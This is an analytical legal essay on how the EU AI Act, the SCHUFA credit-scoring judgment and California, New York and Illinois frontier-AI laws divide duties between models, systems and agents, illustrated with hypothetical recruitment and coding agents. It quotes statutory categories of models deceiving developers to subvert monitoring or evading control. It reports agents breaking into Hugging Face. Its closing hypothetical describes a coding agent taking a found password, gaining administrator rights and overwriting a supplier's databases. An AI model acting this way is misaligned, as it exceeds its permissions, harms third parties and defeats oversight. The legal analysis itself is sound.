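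The definition of an AI system might seem to support the opposite conclusion about systems, because several of its elements resemble the four conditions that Abel and colleagues set for agency. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists seven elements: machine-based operation, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction. The resemblance has a historical explanation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the EU's wording through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In 2019 the OECD used "AI system" and "intelligent agent" as names for the same thing, and defined it almost exactly as the textbook defines an agent.

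By that standard, every AI system is an agent, including a program that recommends films. Computer scientists can reasonably use the word this way, but it doesn't help an insurer who wants to know whether a product will spend money without approval. The Act's definition of an AI system is just as broad. It covers systems that have little autonomy and systems that never adapt, so a company can admit that its product is an AI system without admitting that it is an agent in the narrower sense.

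### Autonomy and tools in the rules for models

The Act has separate rules for models and systems, but some of the rules for models depend on what surrounds the model, so its provider has to consider more than the weights.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists criteria for this decision, including the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its answer on agents, the Commission cites the corresponding entry in the Act, Annex XIII, point (e), and says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

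Weights have no tools of their own, so the Commission must look at a scaffold to apply this criterion. The wording does not specify whose scaffold, so it could be the one the developer offers with the model or one that outsiders built, such as Auto-GPT.

The same thing happens in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a recognised way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk have to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when they manage risks. The Commission cites point 7 of Measure 5.1, points 5 and 7 of Appendix 1.3.1, points 1, 4 and 12 of Appendix 1.3.3, and the second paragraph of Appendix 3.2.

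Sun and colleagues report that the ways of reducing risk listed in Measure 5.1 include filtering inputs and outputs, giving customers access in stages, and supplying safety tools to downstream companies. None of these changes the model's weights. The Act makes the model's provider responsible for reducing systemic risk. Under the Code, the provider may do this, and often will, by controlling the software around the model.

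This seems sensible, since the developer is usually the only company that can test the model thoroughly before anyone else has it. But it means that a company with a dangerous model cannot answer the Commission by pointing out that the model is not an agent, because the relevant question is what the model could do as part of one.

Legislators have also written a rule for systems that extends to models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, prohibits providers from marketing AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible and which lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment suggests safeguards for the system, such as filters and guardrails on prompts, and for the model, such as data cleaning and refusal training.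 A small company that builds an image editor on somebody else's model can add a filter but cannot clean the data that the developer has already used to train the model. The amendment requires only measures that are reasonable for the specific system, so regulators presumably will not expect the company to clean that data.

### Filters, adapters and other parts that are hard to place

Sun and colleagues wanted a definition that would tell a company whether a given component belongs to the model. Their literature search produced 896 papers after they removed duplicates, and 37 of these met their criteria for inclusion. They also reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents by hand. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms across both searches but only 43 of AI models, with some definitions appearing in both searches.

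Much of the confusion came from the OECD. In 2019 it treated a model as a representation of the outside world that a system could use before acting. By 2024 its explanatory memorandum described a model in several incompatible ways, including as a component of a system, as a picture of the system's environment that only informs its decisions, and as the rule that selects its actions. The OECD's 2019 account also allowed a person to be part of a system. A bank employee who approves or refuses a loan based on a computer's credit score could count as the system's actuator, the part that carries out its output.

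The OECD said it intentionally did not address liability in its definition of an AI system. EU legislators then adopted very similar wording in a law whose main purpose is to assign duties to companies. As a result, vague wording that hardly mattered in a discussion of principles can now determine whether a company needs compliance staff.

Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to some environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. They count a component as part of a model only if it is a lasting part of the system and consists of trained parameters.

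| Component | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training produced them |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message | No | It is text |
| Database that the system searches for relevant passages | No | It holds data, not parameters |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | No | It is a setting |
| LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged model | Yes | Training produced it, and it is useless by itself |
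| Filter that follows written rules | No | It has no trained parameters |
| Filter that somebody trained | In some cases | It has trained parameters but may work independently |

An agent's memory, planning software and tools are not trained parameters either, so Sun and colleagues classify agents as systems.

Under Sun and colleagues' test, a trained filter could apparently be part of the model, but in their discussion of the EU they treat output filters as parts of the system, even when a company sells the whole bundle as a "model". The best way to reconcile the two passages is probably to treat a trained filter as a second model inside the same system. They count trained parts as a single model only if the parts jointly produce one result and cannot do so separately, and a filter can usually judge text from any source.

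The distinction between a model and a system matters for safety claims. Suppose a developer writes that its model refuses to help with malware, but most of the refusals come from a filter. The claim is true only of the model and filter together, so someone who steals the weights won't see most of the refusals that customers see on the developer's website.

Developers' own labels do not reliably show whether a document describes a model or a system. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its document for Gemini 3 Pro a "Model Card", though it describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that packaging should not affect anyone's duties, and that whoever sells a bundle containing a general-purpose model remains the provider of that model. They agree with an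 earlier proposal that providers should state in their documentation where they think their model's boundary lies. This would take perhaps a paragraph, and it would make many of the comparisons in this field easier to check.

Two of their cases show how much can depend on the line between model and system. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but these did not change the model, which may still have contained some of the data. In the other case, regulators accused the facial recognition company Clearview AI of violating privacy with a system trained on up to three billion images. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada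 or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ.

Clearview was right that software and a database are different, but the regulators' complaint was about a service that needs both to identify people. Clearview's reply has the same form as the vendor's answer to the insurer in the first section, though the study doesn't show why Clearview chose that reply.

### An agent that screens job applicants

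Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model with 3×10²⁵ operations and sells access to it. Company B writes software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to an e-mail account and a calendar. The resulting agent reads job applications, ranks the applicants, invites those ranked highest to interviews and drafts rejections for the rest. B sells it under its own name as an assistant for recruiters. Company C, a supermarket chain, uses it to process 2,000 applications for 40 jobs.

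A provides a general-purpose model whose training compute is three times the threshold for systemic risk. A has to assess whether the model could cause widespread harm, including when somebody uses it in an agent, and give B enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. A does not have to check whether C's applicants are treated fairly, and it may not know that C exists.

B is the provider of an AI system, and also a downstream provider under Article 3(68) because it builds a model into that system. Nannini and colleagues place agents that screen CVs in the high-risk category under Annex III, point 4(a), so B has to manage the risks of the entire agent, keep logs, maintain the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. A's evaluation of the model cannot fulfil these duties for B. The model might treat two CVs equally when a tester pastes them into a prompt,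 while B's agent ranks one applicant lower because its search tool found an old news story about someone with the same name.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that a company like B start with a complete inventory of its agent's external actions, the data it handles, the other systems it can reach and the people it affects. They consider this more important than classifying the architecture. B's inventory would include the rejection e-mails, which a description of the model would leave out.

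C is the deployer and has a separate set of obligations. It needs to understand from B's instructions what the agent is for and how to use it properly. C is also the only one of the three that can find out whether its recruiters read the applications or simply approve the ranking. (European data protection law has its own rules on automated decisions, which may apply as well.)

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. B might prefer to describe its product as a general office assistant and leave C to decide how to use it, but if B's salespeople promise faster hiring, a disclaimer in the manual will probably not help much. If B did sell a general assistant and C converted it to screen applicants, C could take on the provider's duties under Article 25. B also could not safely assume that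 dividing the agent into several smaller products would avoid the provider's duties, since the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems have a rule on combined systems.

### Does B's scaffold create a new model?

B has changed what A's model can do, but the Act itself does not settle whether this makes B the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an answer.

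Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a company becomes a provider by modifying a model only if this significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission measures this by compute. The modification has to use more than a third of the operations that went into the original training. For A's model the limit is

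3×10²⁵ / 3 = 10²⁵ operations.

B's scaffold used no training compute. Suppose B also fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions, using 10²² operations. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the fine-tuning changes the model, while the loop, the calendar and the e-mail account do not. But B would need a thousand times as much compute to reach the limit, so under the Commission's test it provides a system and not a new model. Even above the limit, B would only have to document its own changes and the data it used for them.

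The guidelines treat A differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the compute test applies only to downstream companies. When the original provider develops its model further, the result remains the same model for legal purposes, however much compute the work takes. A heavy round of training can therefore count as producing a new model if B does it, but only as updating the old one if A does. This is a sensible way to decide who has to file the documents, since A is responsible for its model in either case, but a poor way for a researcher to decide whether last year's safety tests still apply.

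Compute is also a weak sign of changed capabilities, because the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied can improve a model substantially while using little compute. The Commission says it is concerned with significant changes in capabilities, but its measure will miss almost all of those that come from such enhancements.

The Commission can reasonably say that it chose a high threshold so that most companies could build on existing models without taking on a developer's paperwork. A can assess the risk of a cyberattack on the power grid, but thousands of small companies could not each do so. This arrangement only works, however, if A's tests cover what B will build. If B's next product makes the same model much better at breaking into computers, and the product's intended purpose is not high-risk, the Act may not require B to look for the problem.

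Other researchers have suggested replacing or supplementing the compute test. Sun and colleagues discuss two such proposals. One would compare the model's behaviour before and after a change. The other would classify the techniques themselves, treating system prompts and light fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and heavy fine-tuning or jailbreaking as substantial ones. Sun and colleagues object that both proposals test whether a model has changed without first defining what the model is. That objection is fair, but they acknowledge that B cannot tell from their own definition how much change is too much. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

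The test for changes to a system is separate and does not depend on compute. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not anticipate it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification to a high-risk system can require a new assessment, and if C makes the modification, C takes over the provider's duties.

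This test could apply to changes that leave the model itself unchanged. If B's agent keeps notes on which applicants C hires and uses them to rank the next group, it may behave differently in June than in January, even though its weights are the same. B should have planned for this in its assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

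### Which duties apply now

The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. If A released its model before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

B has more time to comply. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, B mainly has to observe the Act's prohibitions and, if the agent chats with applicants, tell them that they are dealing with an AI. C's applicants can rely on data protection law in the meantime. However, while the company that trained the model already faces fines under the Act for neglecting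 its duties, B does not yet have to show that its agent ranks people fairly.

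## Dividing a decision into parts: the SCHUFA judgment and the EU's draft high-risk guidelines

Company B's recruitment agent is high-risk because it ranks job applicants. B might consider selling the agent as two products, one that reads applications and another that scores them, and arguing that neither makes a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a similar argument about credit scores in 2023, more than two years before the European Commission did so for AI systems.

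### A score and a refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives banks and other businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics, and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate, for example, how likely that person is to repay a loan. This probability is the person's score.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

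This was true in the everyday sense, since SCHUFA had not turned down the loan. But the claim also affected what OQ could demand. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. A person subject to such a decision can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it did not owe OQ that information.

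The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

### Why the score counted as a decision

Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation, partly because a recital allows a decision to include "a measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. On the effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application in almost all cases if the score is too low.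 They held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if scoring were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision. It saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22, leaving a gap in protection. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have had to explain its decision if that decision had been automated, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

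The judges in effect used two boundaries. When they asked whether the processing was automated, they looked only at SCHUFA's calculation. Had they included the bank, they would have had to ask what its staff did with the score. They did include the bank when they asked whether the score had a significant effect. Using both boundaries fits the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the effects of automated evaluation, because a bank clerk who nearly always follows the score gives them very little protection. It might still look as if the judges chose whichever boundary gave the answer they wanted. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear that the score was a decision than that the other conditions held.

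The answer makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. The same calculation may be a decision if a bank rejects nearly everyone with a low score, but may not be one if the bank treats the score as one of ten factors. The judgment gives no percentage at which a bank counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that generate scores for others to use, and that these companies may not know how much their customers rely on the scores.

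The CJEU did not ban credit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

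### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

The EU AI Act, unlike Article 22, expressly exempts some preparatory work. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment and credit checks. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system with one of these uses can exempt it from the high-risk rules if the system is intended to do any of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
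- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The exemption exists because such a system typically has no material influence on the outcome. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret the exemption narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade that pupils are applying for is a procedural task, but labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" probably is not, because the label can affect the assessment that follows. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory work, but recommending an outcome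 in the case is not.

Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, so a system profiles people if it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height doesn't necessarily count. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from the company's usual pattern. That task alone could qualify for the exemption, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions, so it profiles them and remains high-risk.

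This exception would probably have defeated SCHUFA's argument without any inquiry into how the banks used its scores. An AI system that produces such scores evaluates people's creditworthiness, a use listed in Annex III, and does so by profiling them, so it would be high-risk even if every bank treated the score as a minor factor.

### When several systems count as one

A provider could still try to use the exemption by dividing a high-risk product into parts that each look procedural. In paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. To prevent circumvention, "split architectures are assessed as a whole". A module that would be exempt by itself loses the exemption if the whole influences key aspects of the decision. The Commission applies the same approach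 to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Paragraph 76 limits the rule by letting a procedural or preparatory function keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines an individual case.

For example, the European Commission would exempt a system that sends each job applicant a personalised e-mail confirming receipt of the application. B could add such a module to its recruitment agent without making the module high-risk, because whether it works has no effect on who gets the job. But if B started recording how quickly applicants reply and used this as a sign of enthusiasm when scoring them, the module would feed the assessment and would no longer be separable in the relevant sense.

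Paragraph 90 is worded more loosely. Read literally, it denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not it affects a decision. The harmless e-mail module would then lose the exemption if B ran it from an agent. Paragraph 90 also refers back to paragraph 72, but that paragraph is about the difference between people and companies, so the reference should presumably be to paragraph 75. The narrower rule in paragraph 75 makes more sense, but the Commission would have to correct the text to make clear that this rule applies.

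### Three modules for job applications

Suppose B divides its agent into three products and sells them to the supermarket chain C. The parser turns each CV into a table of jobs, dates and qualifications. The scorer compares the table with the job description and gives the applicant up to 100 points. The ranker then uses the scores and C's past hiring data to produce a shortlist.

| Module | Assessed by itself | Assessed with the others |
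|---|---|---|
| Parser | Probably exempt, because it organises information without judging applicants | Part of a high-risk system, because the scorer relies on its table |
| Scorer | High-risk, because it evaluates and profiles applicants | Part of the same high-risk system |
| Ranker | High-risk, because its shortlist affects who gets an interview | Part of the same high-risk system |

The draft contains an example much like the parser. The European Commission exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search, because it has no material impact on the selection.

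An error shows why the parser's position changes when B connects it to the scorer. Suppose the scorer gives 4 points for each year of relevant experience, up to 40, and up to 60 points for skills. An applicant with 5 years of experience and 54 points for skills should get

5 × 4 + 54 = 74 points.

If the parser misreads the dates on her CV and records only one year, she gets 1 × 4 + 54 = 58 points. If the last person on the shortlist has 70 points, the mistake keeps her from getting an interview, even though the parser did not evaluate her. A recruiter who found her in a database might have opened the original CV and noticed the mistake, but here the next module uses the wrong number.

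B could simplify the ranker so that it only sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and then argue that the ranker is no longer an AI system. B might well be right, since the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. But this would not help B much, because the scorer is high-risk with or without the ranker.

So in this example the rule on split systems changes the result only for the parser. The rule matters more when every part is harmless on its own. The European Commission also exempts a system that checks applicants' professional accreditations against an official register, and one that schedules interviews. Suppose a hospital connects both to a CV organiser, and the scheduler automatically invites every nurse whose CV lists the required experience and whose registration the checker has confirmed.

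Together the modules decide who gets an interview, though none of them scores or ranks anyone. A nurse who registered under a previous surname might never hear from the hospital. In the draft's version of the accreditation checker, staff follow up such problems by hand, but the hospital has removed that step. Under paragraph 75 the combination would probably be high-risk, even though each module resembles one of the draft's exempt examples.

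It would make no difference if the hospital replaced the fixed connections with a language model that calls the three modules as tools. An authority would still ask what the linked actions do together. It would not have to decide whether the agent is the language model, the program around it or the whole arrangement.

### Adding a recruiter

B might instead leave the product in one piece and require a recruiter to approve every shortlist. Under paragraph 70 of the draft, this does not affect whether the system's use is in Annex III, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The European Commission points out that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use that oversight to argue that the system is not high-risk.

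Under paragraph 71, if a recruiter reads the applications and uses the parser only to find them, this helps to show that the parser performs a narrow task. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring human involvement if the system still does the evaluating.

The draft gives examples in which people have the final say. Recruiters may override a ranking tool, but the tool is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. In another example, a system checks applicants' backgrounds and gives them risk scores. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but the employer may have excluded applicants with a high score before the caseworker sees them.

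A recruiter's approval can matter more under the GDPR, because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If C's recruiters read every application and often disagree with the shortlist, C has a good argument that Article 22 does not apply. B's product is still high-risk under the AI Act. It is also a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it shows people a recommendation and waits. The Act can therefore impose its strictest duties for permitted systems on something many people would not call an agent.

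### Terms of service against marketing

B could also call its product a general office assistant and forbid its use for recruitment in the terms of service, while its website shows the assistant sorting CVs. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the prohibition would not be enough. The European Commission looks at the provider's overall presentation, including its examples and how it positions the product, and B's website promotes the use that its terms exclude.

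The paragraph also applies if B presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The assistant's intended purpose then includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. This seems rather broad. Almost any capable chatbot can compare two CVs, so a company that advertises one for "any task at work" could be marketing a high-risk system without intending to. A provider that wants to exclude recruitment has to do so clearly in all its documents.

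An authority can apply this rule without knowing why the documents disagree. The reason may be that B's lawyers and its marketing team never spoke to each other.

### How much B can rely on the draft, or ignore it

The draft high-risk guidelines are not binding, like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission extended the consultation by a month from its original deadline of 23 June 2026 and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have done so yet, so the paragraphs on combined systems, human involvement and marketing could still change.

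B would be unwise to ignore them for that reason. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. If B disagrees with that approach, it will probably have to explain why to one of those authorities.

B could also go to court, where the SCHUFA judgment would help the Commission, though perhaps less than it first seems. The judges in that case interpreted an undefined word in a law whose purpose favoured a broad reading. Article 6(3) is an exemption that legislators deliberately wrote for preparatory tasks, and B could argue that the Commission is withdrawing it. The best answer is that the exemption covers only systems that do not materially influence a decision, and a parser that supplies all the facts for an automatic score does influence it materially,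 however simple the parser's task is. The SCHUFA judgment also shows that the CJEU is willing to consider whether a narrow reading would make a law easy to circumvent.

A more practical objection is that the provider makes the first assessment itself. If B thinks its parser is exempt, it has to document why and register the parser in an EU database, but B does not need anyone's permission to sell it. The European Commission lists what the assessment should contain, including the intended purpose, the condition B relies on and why the parser does not profile people. The list does not expressly include the other systems that the parser will supply with data. Someone who looked up the parser in the database might therefore see an accurate description of a harmless module and learn nothing about the scorer.

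Authorities can re-examine the classification and order B to correct it. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system in order to circumvent the rules. As the European Commission describes these powers, an authority can treat the three modules as one high-risk system based only on how they work together, but this particular fine depends on why B classified them as it did. This distinction is sensible because the applicants face the same risk whether B divided the product to avoid the law or to make it easier to maintain.

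B may not need to divide its agent for a while. The high-risk rules for recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. B could sell the whole agent before that date and leave it unchanged. But companies update agents often, and B might struggle to avoid a significant change for years.

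### A module-maker who does not know

So far B has made all three modules and knows how they fit together. Suppose instead that a small company, D, sells only the parser, for organising old CVs, and that C connects it to a scorer from another supplier. D has to assess its product before putting it on the market, when D may not know that C exists.

If an authority applied paragraph 90 literally, D's exempt parser could become high-risk because of something a customer did after buying it. That would be hard on D and would discourage companies from selling simple components. Other parts of the draft suggest a fairer result. A system's intended purpose is the one its provider gives it, and under Article 25 a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) likewise warns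 that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs, even if it did not develop the original technology. The duties would then probably fall on C, which chose to combine the products. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the matter.

This is fairer to D, but C would have to answer for the combined system, and D may be the only one who knows how often the parser misreads dates. Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It also generally requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on what information the supplier will share. These duties make a gap like the one that worried the CJEU less likely,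 but C would first have to tell D about the scorer. SCHUFA knew that banks used its scores to decide on loans, whereas D may have good reason to think nobody uses its parser to decide anything.

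## American state laws that attribute conduct to models

California, New York and Illinois place their main duties for advanced AI on the companies that train the models. Their laws also describe the worst dangers as things a model does, whereas the EU AI Act mostly describes what companies supply.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety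 Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following one template, and much of their wording is identical.

### What a model does in the statutes

In all three states, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This threshold is ten times the one above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

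AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve "a frontier model doing any of the following":

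- "providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of SB 315. The model is the grammatical subject of every item. The first item is compatible with the claim that the model is a tool, since a person may be making the weapon with the model's help. The other two describe something much more like an agent, although none of the laws defines "agent".

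The comparison with human crimes is difficult to apply because murder and theft usually require a certain state of mind. An official would have to imagine a person doing what the model did and decide what that person would have intended. The comparison does not apply to cyberattacks, but none of the three laws defines a cyberattack.

The meaning of "model" in these passages is also unclear. California and New York define an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" with some level of autonomy, whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. This is very close to the EU's definition of an AI *system*. Yet the same laws identify a frontier model by its training compute and define a model weight as a parameter inside it, which suggests a trained network. An official may therefore have to treat the model as weights when counting operations and as a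 running product when asking who attacked the server, because weights alone cannot attack one. The Illinois text defines artificial intelligence, by reference to another state law, but doesn't define an AI model.

All three laws cover the scaffold under the term "other software". Deploying a model includes making it available for someone else to combine with other software. Harm from such a combination falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". So a developer cannot avoid the law merely by showing that its model needed a scaffold to cause harm, but it can dispute how much the model contributed.

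### Which incidents a developer must report

The three laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring.

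The fourth kind requires no injury or damage, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. This passage also comes closest to attributing to the model a purpose of its own.

The main differences between the states are in what happens next.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
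| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year, from 2028 in the engrossed text |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

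*Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that narrowed California's bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The analysis documents a motive for narrowing the list of incidents, but making the model the subject of those incidents was a separate choice.

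The narrower list has already excluded one incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to expand the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The proposal would cover smaller incidents but would still attribute the conduct to the model.

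### Duties that begin with training

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced New York's original compute-based test for size with a revenue test like California's.

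Every frontier developer must report critical incidents and publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. In New York and Illinois, only large developers face penalties for failing to report an incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

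A company that only builds a scaffold has none of these duties. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. Even fine-tuning the model would probably not change this. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If a company used 10²³ operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2×10²⁶, its own compute would be a thousandth of the threshold. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose compute counts but probably means the same thing.

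A more broadly worded clause in the New York and Illinois laws provides for a penalty of $1,000 a day if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The penalty presumably applies only to large frontier developers, because the same section requires only them to file the statement. Read alone, though, the clause could also cover a company that runs an agent, since that company arguably operates the model inside it.

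The first version of New York's law addressed scaffolds more directly. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it required developers to describe in detail how they tested for several risks, including the model's "combination with other software". The amended law instead requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A careful developer would still test the model in good scaffolds, but the amended text does not specifically require it.

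The amended RAISE Act also leaves a large developer free to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The scaffold's builder could therefore become part of the developer's defence without having any duties under the Act. (California's AB 316 restricts a different defence, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.)

### A coding agent on somebody else's server

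Suppose a firm with twelve employees sells a coding agent built on a large developer's model, which was trained with 2×10²⁶ operations. The firm's scaffold lets the agent run any command without approval. A customer asks it to fix a failing test. The agent traces the failure to a supplier's server, finds a password in an old configuration file, logs in, exploits a flaw to gain administrator rights, and overwrites several databases. The supplier loses $400,000, but nobody is hurt.

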